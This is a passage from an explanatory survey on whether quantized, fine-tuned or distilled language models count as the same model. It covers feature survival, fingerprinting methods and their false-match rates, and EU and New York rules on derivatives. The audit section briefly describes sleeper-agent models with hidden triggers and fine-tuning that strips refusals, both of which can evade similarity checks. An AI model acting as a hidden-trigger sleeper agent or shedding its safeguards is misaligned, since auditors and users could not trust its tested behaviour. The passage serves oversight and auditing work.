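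Granite-4.0-H-1B included the requested word in 91% of its outputs before quantization and 89% after, but the share of correct definitions fell from 84% to 48%. The quantized model wrote that "dirge" was not a recognised English word, then used it in a sentence about travelling through Europe. Perplexity rose by similar amounts in Granite (48%) and Qwen2.5-7B (45%), but Qwen lost only 4% of its correct definitions, so the rise in perplexity did not show which model had lost more.

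Six of the eight smallest models lost significantly more rare-word definitions than common-word ones, whereas Duan found that rare features are not especially fragile. Singh and colleagues suggest that a definition combines many features, so it can fail when each is only slightly blurred, but they did not look inside the models to test this.

The two studies also hardly overlap in what they measure. The typical word on the list occurs about once in 4.6 million words of English. A feature specific to such a word would be active far less often than Duan's limit of one token in a thousand, and would probably never be active in 500,000 tokens of text. Duan's results therefore do not show what happens to features for rare words.

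Very low precision may also cause a different kind of failure. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) distinguishes models in which errors accumulate but the computation stays intact from models in which components stop working. When components stop working, as Singh and colleagues summarise it, even inserting clean activations from the original model does not restore the right answer. A frozen SAE is a reasonable tool only when the computation stays intact.

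### Which bit-width supports a transferred finding

At 8 bits, most findings about the original model's features should still hold in the quantized copy. About 98–99% of the features Duan counted survived, steering vectors hardly changed, and the panda preference stayed close to its original strength. Mistral scored lower in mathematics, which is a reason to check the relevant ability as well. At 7 and 6 bits, it is fairly safe to assume that a finding about a strong feature in an early layer still holds, but a finding about a weak feature in a later layer needs to be measured again on the copy.

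The evidence supports carrying over broad directions, such as sentiment or toxicity, to 4-bit models, at least with NF4. It does not show that an individual SAE feature still responds to the same tokens, or that a behaviour is as strong as before. The number of bits alone does not determine what survives. HQQ and NF4 gave opposite results, and two providers' GGUF files of Llama-3.2-1B lost 61% and 44% of their definitions at the same nominal precision, so researchers have to test the exact file they use.

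Nearly all models of at least one billion parameters retained their definitions of rare words when quantized to standard 4-bit GGUF files. This is an encouraging sign that behaviour survives quantization, but it does not test whether features do. Below 4 bits, a finding from the original model is only a hypothesis about the quantized copy, particularly for models under two billion parameters.

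## Testing whether one model descends from another

Studies of quantized copies start from a known source, but the source of other models can be in doubt because anyone can fine-tune a published model and release the result as their own. Fingerprinting tests for descent by comparing properties that models already have, such as their weights, activations or answers to selected questions. It differs from watermarking, in which the developer adds a mark before release. Most fingerprints use whole activations or weight matrices instead of individual features, but like feature matching, they can find similarities between unrelated models.

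Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, set two requirements for a fingerprint. It must be robust, so that a derivative still scores high against its source after fine-tuning, pruning, quantization or merging. It must also be unique, so that an unrelated model scores low even if it has the same architecture. Robustness alone is not enough, because a fingerprint that gave every pair of models the top score would be robust but could not distinguish derivatives from unrelated models.

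### Centered kernel alignment and its bias

Fingerprints that use activations mostly rely on centered kernel alignment (CKA). To compute it, researchers run the same n texts through both models and take one activation per text. They subtract each model's average activation, then calculate the dot product of every two activations within a model. This gives one table of n × n numbers for each model, K and L. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, read as long lists:

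CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

The score can compare models of different widths. Rotating a model's activations does not affect it, because their dot products stay the same, and neither does scaling all the activations by the same factor, because the factor cancels out. Stretching the activations more in some directions than in others changes the score.

The trouble comes from the diagonal of each table, which holds the dot product of every activation with itself. For random activations with d independent coordinates of variance 1, these entries are about d, while the other entries are only about √d in size and vary in sign. If d is much larger than n, the diagonal dominates both tables, so they look alike whatever the models represent. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give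 an approximation for random data. If both models have width d, it reduces to

CKA ≈ d / (d + n + 1)

With 200 texts and 8,192 dimensions, two unrelated sets of random activations would have an uncorrected CKA score of 8,192/8,393, or 0.976. Tang and colleagues got this score when they generated two such sets. Adding texts lowers the score slowly, and even 100,000 texts would give about 0.08. A corrected version, debiased CKA, leaves out each text's similarity to itself and adjusts for the averages that the centering removes. It gave 0.001 for the same random data. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) uses debiased CKA as its main measure because adding noise to activations raised the uncorrected score.

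This bias is much smaller for real activations than for random ones. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced CKA as a fingerprint and tested it with 200 texts on Llama 2 7B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. Random data of that size would score about 0.95, but unrelated models averaged only 0.24, while derivatives averaged 0.96. This is probably because real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so they behave as if they had far fewer dimensions.

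### Unrelated models that score high

Even after the bias is corrected, unrelated models can have CKA scores well above zero. Tang and colleagues compared seven pretrained models from the Falcon, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen families, none derived from another, on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Debiased CKA ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 and averaged 0.69. When they gave the same seven architectures random weights, the average fell to 0.46. Architecture and shared input texts therefore explain part of the similarity, and training adds more, as the universality hypothesis would predict. How much training adds is less certain, because *Convergence Without Understanding* found random models more alike than trained ones. The two studies may differ in their models, texts or version of CKA.

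A repeat of the REEF test, using layer 18, also included each model's instruction-tuned version. Without the correction, unrelated pairs averaged 0.72 and related pairs 0.84. With the correction, the averages fell to 0.65 and 0.80, but the two groups still overlapped. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 0.685 against Qwen2.5-7B-Base and 0.674 against its own instruction-tuned version.

These scores for unrelated models are far above the 0.24 in the original REEF study, even though both tests used TruthfulQA. The newer models that Tang and colleagues tested may resemble one another more, or the two research teams may have computed the score differently. The choice of text can also change scores this much. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, compared Llama 2 7B with seven unrelated models and got scores of 0.19 to 0.24 on TruthfulQA but 0.59 to 0.68 on SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews. A CKA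 of 0.7 therefore can't be interpreted until someone has measured unrelated models on the same text.

### Six fingerprints on one benchmark

Tang and colleagues compared six fingerprints on 56 models, eight from each of seven families. Each family has a base model, its instruction-tuned version and six further derivatives, including merged, quantized and distilled ones. They treated each base and instruction-tuned model as a possible source and paired it with every other model, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. They classified a pair as related if it scored at least 0.5.

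| Method | What it compares | Mean, related pairs | Mean, unrelated pairs | Related pairs detected | Unrelated pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | weights | 0.906 | 0.034 | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | products of weight matrices | 0.933 | 0.003 | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | activations | 0.889 | 0.728 | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | activations along concept directions | 0.898 | 0.692 | 100% | 2.1% |
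| AttnDiff | attention patterns | 0.988 | 0.751 | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP | changes in activations between layers | 0.887 | 0.248 | 100% | 100% |

PCS can't read the quantized files, so its row covers only 84 related and 588 unrelated pairs. TrFP is the method Tang and colleagues propose.

The table makes some of the rivals look worse than they are, because a fixed threshold of 0.5 suits some scores better than others. *Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) tested REEF without a threshold on 34 models, 22 of them with a documented parent. It measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation). REEF reached 0.97 when the unrelated models came from other families, so its scores contain information about descent that a threshold of 0.5 discards. REEF is less reliable at identifying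 the exact parent, which it ranked first in 15 of the 22 cases.

Changing the threshold would not fix every method. PCS scored pruned versions of Llama 2 at only 0.02 to 0.03, no higher than its average score for unrelated models. TrFP is the only one of the six methods with no errors in either direction, so every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair.

Results on distilled models in such benchmarks provide little evidence about whether a student can be matched to its teacher. Tang and colleagues count a distilled model as related to the family they list it under, almost certainly that of its base. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, use a benchmark with the same seven families and the same numbers of models and pairs, and they explicitly group distilled models by base. One of their Mistral derivatives learned from a DeepSeek-R1 student built on Qwen, but they count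 it as related to Mistral and unrelated to Qwen. These tests therefore measure whether a method can identify the family whose weights a distilled model inherited. If the method also matched the student to a teacher from another family in the benchmark, that match would count as an error.

### Comparing the route through the layers

TrFP compares how activations change from layer to layer, which Tang and colleagues call the computational trajectory. Let h₀ be the activation of a text's last token before the first layer, and h₁, h₂ and so on its activations after each layer. (A "layer" here is an attention layer together with its feed-forward layer.) For each step from hₗ to hₗ₊₁, the method records three numbers:

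ρₗ = ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖ / ‖hₗ‖

δₗ = ρₗ − ρₗ₋₁

eₗ = ‖hₗ₊₁ − h₀‖

The first is the size of the layer's change relative to its input, the second is how this differs from the previous layer (set to zero for the first), and the third is the total distance from the start. Here is a two-dimensional example:

| | Activation | Change | ρ | δ | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 4) | – | – | – | – |
| After the first layer | (6, 8) | (3, 4) | 1 | 0 | 5 |
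| After the second layer | (6, 0) | (0, −8) | 0.8 | −0.2 | 5 |

The second layer makes the larger change in absolute terms, but it partly undoes the first, so the distance from the start stays at 5. All three numbers depend only on lengths, so they stay the same when a model is rotated or its coordinates are reordered, and they can be compared across models of different widths.

The method next subtracts the average over all texts at each layer and divides by each number's overall spread. The adjusted numbers show which texts a layer changes more or less than usual. To compare two models, the method takes the cosine similarity of these numbers for each text at matching relative depths, then averages over 200 texts and all matched layers.

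Tang and colleagues argue that this separates the groups because unrelated models may reach similar activations by different steps, whereas a derivative inherits the weights that determine its source's steps. The scores of derivatives fit this explanation. Versions of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on up to 700 billion tokens scored above 0.999 against the original, and a version pruned to 1.3 billion parameters scored 0.88. ρ seems to provide most of the information, since a test using it alone detected 98% of the related pairs and rejected all the unrelated ones.

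The benchmark lacks the hardest case, two models with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. Such models might well take similar steps. One score is also suspicious. A version of Llama 2 pruned to 2.7 billion parameters scored 0.91 against the original, but 0.9996 after further instruction tuning. More training should move a pruned model away from its source, if it moves it at all. REEF's score for the same model rose from 0.67 to 0.999, while the score from ICS, which uses weights, hardly changed. The increases are more likely to come from a fault in the activation measurements than from a real return to the source.

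### Tests on the weights

Some weight-based tests need no input texts, so nobody can change the result by choosing different ones. ICS also uses input tokens, and Zhang, Xu and Zheng found tokens that raised the similarity between two unrelated models' fingerprints from 28% to 95%. Their own method, SELF, uses only the weights. To recognise disguised copies, it uses quantities that stay the same when someone changes the weights without changing the model's output. These include the singular values of W_Q W_Kᵀ, the product of an attention layer's query and key matrices. Stretching the space inside the attention layer doesn't change this product, and rotating or reordering the residual stream doesn't change its singular values. SELF also uses the eigenvalues of W_QᵀW_K, which are unchanged for similar reasons.

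The SELF fingerprint contains the 256 largest values of each kind from each of the first eight layers, with each list scaled to unit length. The distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding values in their fingerprints.

| Pair | Distance |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and its 4-bit copy | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3.4 |
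| Llama 3.1 8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 21.0 |
| Llama 2 7B and a version pruned to 1.3B | 23.3 |
| Llama 2 7B and Mistral-7B (unrelated) | 34.5 |

The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 are much closer to their base models than some ordinary fine-tuned models are to theirs. The test correctly traces the distilled models to Alibaba's and Meta's weights, but it can't detect that R1 generated their training text.

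Zhang, Xu and Zheng count a pair as related if the distance is below 24. They chose this threshold partly because it gave the highest accuracy, 99.6%, on LeafBench, a benchmark of 65 models from seven lineages, so that figure is somewhat optimistic. It is fairer to compare methods at the same false-positive rate, the share of unrelated pairs wrongly called related. At a rate of 1%, SELF detected 97.9% of the related pairs, ICS 88.8% and REEF 62.7%. SELF and ICS have nearly the same AUC, 0.986 and 0.987, despite this difference. SELF's main misses involved a merged model that contained only a small proportion of TinyLlama's weights, and it is debatable how far such a model descends from TinyLlama.

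A similarity score doesn't give the probability that an unrelated pair of models would score as high, even if it separates the tested models well. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) calculates that probability exactly. Its null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights. The order of the neurons in a feed-forward layer is arbitrary, so if the hypothesis is true, neuron 37 of one model is no more likely to resemble neuron 37 of the other than to resemble any other neuron in that model's layer.

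The test pairs the neurons of the two models one-to-one by the similarity of their weights or activations, then checks whether the pairing preserves their order. It measures this by the rank correlation

r = 1 − 6 Σᵢ (i − π(i))² / (h(h² − 1))

where h is the number of neurons and π(i) is the position of neuron i's partner. If every neuron pairs with its namesake, r is 1. For independent models, every order is equally likely, so with only ten neurons this would happen once in 3,628,800 cases. Real layers have thousands of neurons, and the test combines the evidence from all layers into one p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models are independent.

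Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, and it identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. For derivatives of Llama 2, including one trained on a further 750 billion tokens, the p-value was below about 10⁻³⁰⁸, the limit of the computer's number format. Zhu and colleagues also trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random weights, a case missing from the trajectory benchmark. The p-values stayed between 0.12 and 0.82, so the test gave no false alarm. Comparing output probabilities was much less reliable. The predictions of CodeLlama, a derivative of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models did.

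The exact test requires both models to have the same architecture and fails if someone has reordered the neurons. A second version handles both problems. In many current models, each feed-forward neuron multiplies two separately computed numbers, and reordering the neurons has to move both together. The test therefore matches the two models' neurons once by the first number and once by the second, then checks whether the two matchings agree. Its results aren't guaranteed to be valid p-values, but for the 141 independent model pairs they were distributed much as p-values should be. The test also identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B were used by Meta to build the smaller Llama 3.2 models.

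Zhu and colleagues define a model distilled from another model's outputs as independent of that model if its starting weights were independent of it. By this definition, an R1 student is independent of R1.

### Tests on the outputs

An outsider often has access only to a model's answers. Zhang, Safronov and Martin use multiple-choice questions that the source model gets wrong. A peculiar wrong answer is stronger evidence of descent than a correct one, because capable models share most correct answers. From 3,000 questions, their method, Stemma, selects 40 on which the source prefers the same wrong option by a clear margin, even when the options are reordered, and an unrelated model usually doesn't choose that option. Stemma then asks the suspect model these questions with the options in four different orders and counts how often the suspect gives the source's answer.

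In one example, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B agreed with its base on 39 of the 40 selected questions, while Qwen3-1.7B agreed with that base on 10, as many as expected from guessing. On 40 random questions, the two models agreed with the base on 32 and 21, respectively. Across the whole benchmark, Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%, while the same procedure with random questions detected 14.3%.

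Four earlier output-based methods detected only 7% to 19%, partly because they are sensitive to prompt format. Base models received plain text, while most suspects received the same text inside a chat template. When every model received plain text, the best of the four detected 81.6%, compared with 89.8% for Stemma. Stemma's main advantage is that it works despite differences in how people deploy models.

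Zeng and colleagues' method, BReF, uses the log probabilities a model gives to all four options of a multiple-choice question, rather than only the option it chooses. It makes 13 small changes to the text of each question and records how each change shifts those log probabilities. Two models score high if their probabilities shift in the same directions. BReF ranked the documented parent first in all 22 cases. It separated parents from unrelated families perfectly, but was less accurate when the alternatives were other members of the same family, with an AUC of 0.90.

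| Method | Access to the suspect model | Benchmark | Related pairs detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELF | weights | LeafBench | 97.9% |
| ICS | weights | LeafBench | 88.8% |
| REEF | activations | LeafBench | 62.7% |
| Stemma | text only | 56 models | 87.8% |

The two benchmarks contain different models, so the difference between SELF and Stemma is only a rough guide. The 1% false-positive limit is also imprecise because it allows only six errors among 672 unrelated pairs, so a few unusually similar models determine the threshold.

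### How many false matches to expect

TrFP made no errors on 672 unrelated pairs, but its true false-positive rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p and the pairs are independent, the probability of no errors is (1 − p)⁶⁷². This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/672) ≈ 0.0045

A false-positive rate of 0.45% is therefore still compatible with the perfect result at the 95% confidence level. Suppose a company searches a million public models for derivatives of its own models, and ten exist. At this rate, the search would find the ten along with about 4,500 unrelated models, so only about one match in 450 would be real. At a rate of 1%, there would be about 10,000 false matches.

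The pairs aren't independent either, because each model occurs in many of them. Zeng and colleagues therefore resample whole suspect models, rather than individual pairs, when they estimate uncertainty. In the trajectory benchmark, the 672 pairs come from only 21 combinations of families. If each combination counted as one observation, the same calculation would allow a false-positive rate of up to 13%. The right limit is presumably between the two figures.

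The same test is much more informative about a single suspect model. Suppose other evidence, such as an unusual tokenizer, already makes descent 50% likely. If the test has a false-positive rate of 0.45% and misses no derivatives, a match raises the probability of descent to 1/(1 + 0.0045), or 99.6%. Zhang, Safronov and Martin similarly advise against basing an accusation on a score alone, and recommend combining it with documentation, licences and development records.

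Exact p-values are better suited to searching through many models. A company that accepted only p-values below 10⁻⁹ could test a million independent models and expect 0.001 false matches, and the Llama 2 derivatives would still easily meet that threshold. This false-match rate is guaranteed only for models with the same architecture and for ordinary training methods, which treat all neurons alike. With any of these tests, a weak match is harder to interpret, because a developer may have altered the model to hide its origin.

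## What an identity judgment needs beyond similarity

A test that always identified descent correctly would still not settle whether a derivative counts as the same model as its source. Identity is transitive, meaning that if A is the same model as B, and B is the same model as C, then A is the same model as C. Similarity above a threshold is not transitive, so no similarity score can establish identity by itself.

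### Why high correlations do not chain

Suppose a feature's strengths in models A and B have a correlation of 0.9 across tokens, and its strengths in B and C do too. If r₁ and r₂ are these two correlations, the correlation between A and C must lie in the range

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)) = 0.81 ± 0.19

If a feature's strength in model A and its strength in model C each have a correlation of 0.9 with its strength in model B, the correlation between A and C can be as low as 0.62. This happens when A and C differ from B in opposite ways. For example, let b be the feature's strength in B, in standard deviations from its mean, and let n be noise with the same standard deviation as b and no correlation with it. If the strength is 0.9b + 0.44n in A and 0.9b − 0.44n in C, both have a correlation of 0.9 with b, but noise that raises the strength in A lowers it in C.

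Opposite errors are the worst case. If the errors at each step are unrelated, the correlations simply multiply, but they still fall below 0.9 after two steps:

| Steps with a correlation of 0.9 | First and last model, unrelated errors | First and last model, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.66 | −0.23 |

Duan's rule requires a correlation above 0.9 for a feature to count as surviving. Under this rule, a feature could survive quantization, then survive fine-tuning of the quantized copy, and still not count as surviving from the original model to the final version. A stricter threshold only delays the problem. Each step would need a correlation of about 0.999 to guarantee 0.9 after ten steps.

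Calling two models the same whenever a chain of sufficiently similar models connects them would make the relation transitive, but it would also make all models with the same architecture the same model. Changing a model's weights in a million tiny steps can turn it into any other model with that architecture, with each version behaving almost exactly like the one before. Comparing every derivative directly with the source prevents this drift, but two derivatives can each be close enough to the source and still be too different from each other.

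Matches can also be one-sided, whereas identity is symmetric. Suppose a teacher has 10,000 features and its student has 4,000, each matching a different teacher feature. Then 100% of the student's features match, but only 40% of the teacher's do. This would suggest that the student kept a subset of the teacher's features, but not that the two models are the same.

Even relatedness by descent is not transitive if training on another model's text counts as descent. R1-Distill-Llama-8B would then descend from both Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1, but neither of those two models descends from the other.

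### When two programs are the same algorithm

Computer scientists have a similar problem deciding when two programs express the same algorithm. Programs in different languages can express the same algorithm, and programs that compute the same results can use different ones. The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise definition of this sameness. It would have to be an equivalence relation, meaning that every program is equivalent to itself and the relation is symmetric and transitive. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no such relation captures the ordinary notion.

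One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. The modern version divides and keeps the remainder. For 21 and 6, the remainder is 3, which divides 6, so the answer is 3. Euclid's version subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal: (21, 6), (15, 6), (9, 6), (3, 6), (3, 3). This takes more steps, but a child who has not learned division can do it. Most mathematicians would call both versions the Euclidean algorithm, but one can reasonably argue that they are different algorithms.

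Whether two programs count as the same can depend on the level at which they are described. On a very simple machine that writes the number 5 as five strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so two versions of a division program become the same program. Whether a rotated copy of a neural network matches its source also depends on the level of description.

Blass and colleagues also argue that whether two algorithms count as the same depends on the purpose of the comparison. When one program's output is another's input, a programmer can store the whole intermediate output, which is faster, or recompute each character whenever the second program needs it, which uses less memory. The difference matters on a small device but may be a detail on a large one. A mathematician who uses an algorithm in a proof cares more about the underlying idea than about speed or memory.

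Judgments that two algorithms are the same can fail to be transitive even when one person makes them all for one purpose. To put exam papers in alphabetical order, a teacher can divide them into small stacks, sort each stack by inserting papers one at a time, and then merge the stacks. Using stacks of six instead of five hardly seems to change the algorithm. But with stacks of one paper it is mergesort, and with a single stack of all the papers it is insertion sort, so a series of small changes connects two algorithms that most people would call different. This is a version of the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, although removing enough grains does.

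Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* lists changes that leave a program essentially the same and defines an algorithm as a whole class of programs connected by such changes. Yanofsky concedes that the choice of changes is subjective. The options range from treating every program as its own algorithm to treating all programs that compute the same function as one algorithm. *Galois Theory of Algorithms* (2010) describes the original list as one tentative answer to which programs are similar.

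The right level of description can depend on the purpose. The theory in *Interactive Small-Step Algorithms I* (2007) requires a precise relation, so the paper counts two algorithms as equivalent only if they have the same states and behave the same way in every possible situation. Blass and colleagues accept a similar relation as precise but find it too strict for ordinary use, because under it merely renaming a variable can produce a different algorithm.

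The two positions are compatible, and both apply to AI models. "Gives identical outputs on every input" is a proper equivalence relation. It counts an exactly rotated copy as the same model but excludes an 8-bit copy, which most people would want to include. A definition that tolerates small differences needs a partly arbitrary cut-off, but the purpose of the judgment can still determine which property to measure and which mistakes are worse.

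### Four cases

The table compares four kinds of model with a source. For the student, the source is its teacher.

| Model | Descent from the source | Behaviour | Internal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized copy | through weights | nearly the same at 8 bits, less predictable at 4 bits and below | nearly all tested features kept at 8 bits, many degraded at 4 bits with plain rounding |
| Fine-tuned model | through weights | can change greatly where training aimed to change it | mostly the same directions, some used in new contexts |
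| Student on another base | through text only | similar on the kind of tasks it learned from | unknown beyond what most models share |
| Independently trained model | none | can be similar on common tasks | many common features match after a suitable map |

Each criterion groups the models differently. Grouping by descent through weights puts the quantized copy and the fine-tuned model with the source and excludes the other two. Judged by behaviour, a student may be closer to its teacher than a fine-tuned model is to its source. For example, a chatbot fine-tuned to answer every question in legal French keeps nearly all the original's weights but may behave less like the original than a student trained on the original's answers does.

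Internal features may not distinguish a student built on a different base from an independently trained model, because nobody has shown that such students acquire features specific to their teacher. A missing feature also does not show that the model lacks an ability. Whether a derivative is "the same model" can therefore be answered clearly only for a particular use, if at all.

### Whether a shutdown order covers a derivative

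Suppose a regulator orders a company to shut down a model because it helps people carry out cyberattacks. If the order covered only the exact weight file, the company could avoid it by rounding the weights to 8 bits, which changes almost every number but hardly affects what the model does. An order covering every model with similar features would include unrelated models from other companies.

The best starting point for judging identity is whether one model's weights derive from another's. This criterion covers quantized and fine-tuned copies, and tests on the weights can detect most of them with few false matches. An order against a dangerous model should cover its descendants but not automatically its ancestors. If the dangerous ability came from fine-tuning, the base model may lack it, and so may other models made from that base.

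An order that relies on descent alone can still cover too much or too little. A heavily pruned descendant may have lost the dangerous ability, so its developer should be able to apply for an exemption by showing this in tests. A student model built on a different base may have learned the ability from the original model's text, and a test on the student's weights would not link the two. To cover such students, the order has to refer to the dangerous behaviour or to the use of the original model's outputs in training. If the regulator is acting because the weights were stolen rather than because the model is dangerous, the order can rely on descent alone.

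### Carrying over a safety audit

An audit supports conclusions about how a model behaves under certain conditions, so the main test of whether those conclusions apply to a derivative is how the derivative behaves under the same conditions. Being derived from the audited model is a reason to expect similar results, but a little fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals while leaving nearly all its weights close to their original values.

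Features matter when the audit relied on them. For example, if auditors approved a model because a probe detects deception in its middle layers, someone has to check that the probe still works in the derivative. Behavioural tests are also needed, because the hidden preference for pandas grew under HQQ quantization even though the direction representing it hardly changed in strength.

An average similarity score is a poor basis for either check. Suppose 9,990 of a source model's 10,000 features have a correlation of 0.99 with their counterparts in a derivative, and the other ten have a correlation of zero. The average is still 0.989. If those ten features make the source model refuse requests for help with weapons, the derivative may be dangerous despite its high score. Averaging over tokens instead of features could hide the difference even more, because such features are rarely active.

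A comparison can completely miss a difference between two models because of the text it uses. A feature that is active on average once in ten million tokens has a 95% chance of never being active in a sample of 500,000. If one model is a "sleeper agent" that behaves differently when it sees a trigger tag, a comparison on text without that tag could miss the difference no matter how many tokens it used.

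Reporting the lowest score instead of the average would not solve this, because a few features will match badly even between two dictionaries of the same model. Auditors would do better to list in advance the features and behaviours that their conclusions depend on, test each one on text that should trigger it, and steer or remove each feature to check that it still has the same effect. These tests cover only the dangers auditors have thought of, so they also need a broader search for new behaviour.

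The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already allows some reliance on earlier evaluations. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code must have outside experts evaluate their models, but they can claim an exemption by showing, partly through benchmark comparisons, that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Companies are also exempt from publishing certain summaries for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

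This rule is reasonable for small changes, but benchmark averages can miss rare failures for the same reason that feature averages can. Being similarly safe is also not transitive, so if a company could compare each new version with the last exempt one, many small changes could add up to a large difference that no outside expert had examined. Comparing every version with the model the experts tested would prevent this.

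### Settling ownership

The main factual question in deciding ownership is who made the model and what they made it from. Similar features provide almost no evidence of copying, but a very small p-value from a test on the weights is strong evidence, especially if development records support it.

Descent does not settle who has which rights, because the source model's developer may have permitted the derivative. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a licence counts as free and open-source only if it lets people modify the model and distribute it. The Commission adds that they should be able to distribute the result under different terms, even closed commercial ones. A company can therefore sell a closed model that undoubtedly descends from someone else's open one.

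If a student model is trained on a teacher's text but starts from a different base model, the base model's licence applies to the student's weights because they come from that base. Whether the teacher's developer also has a claim depends on the terms under which it provided the text, and perhaps on the law that protects such text. Similar outputs may help show that the student learned from the teacher, but they do not show that the training was prohibited.

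### How current law draws the line

The European Commission's guidelines interpret the EU's AI Act, which regulates general-purpose models. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They acknowledge that distillation, quantization and merging make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, so they define "model" broadly. Under this definition, a model begins with its large pre-training run, and everything the provider (the company that releases it) later does to it counts as part of the same model.

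A provider's own quantized copy is therefore the same model, even if its features change. A student that the provider distils may be too, though this is less clear if the student has its own large pre-training run. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to have a model recalled from the market, and a recall would presumably include the provider's quantized copies. The guidelines cover who has which obligations, so they do not settle how far a recall would apply to versions made by others.

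The European Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of the modified version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). As a rough test, this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the compute (the number of calculations) used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning will fall below this limit.

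For many large language models, training compute is approximately

C ≈ 6PD

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If P stays the same, the limit is simply a third of the original number of tokens. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model that learned from 15 trillion tokens. It would need more than 5 trillion tokens to exceed the limit. A set of 800,000 reasoning samples with 5,000 tokens each contains only 4 billion, or 0.03% of the original amount, yet training on it can change the model's behaviour considerably. Removing a model's refusals can take even less. The compute test is easy to apply, but it is a poor measure of what changed.

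The one-third compute limit can also miss large changes made in small steps. If three companies modify a model in turn, each adding 30% to the compute used so far, the total more than doubles (1.3³ ≈ 2.2), but no company exceeds the limit. The Commission could still assess such a case individually, because the limit is only indicative.

The guidelines treat a model that starts from another model's weights differently from one trained on another model's outputs. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under the guidelines, this total includes the compute used to train any weights the model starts from, but not the compute used to train a teacher model. Suppose two companies each spend 4 × 10²⁴ operations on training. One starts from weights that took 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so its model's total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the threshold.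 The other trains a student on text from a teacher that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The student's total is 4 × 10²⁴, plus the compute used to generate the text if the text is not public, so it will probably stay below the threshold.

New York first included distilled models in its law and then removed them. The original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models distilled from them if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. It defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities, so a model had to both derive from the larger one and behave similarly. A student model fine-tuned on a few billion tokens would have cost far less than $5 million,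 so even the original act would not have covered it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amended version drops the rule on distillation. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A student of a frontier model is therefore covered only if its own training exceeds that threshold, however closely it resembles its teacher.

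The final act still requires a judgment about sameness. A developer must publish a new report before or when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but the act does not define "substantially". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide what counts. Two companies could therefore make the same change to similar models, and only one could have to publish a new report.
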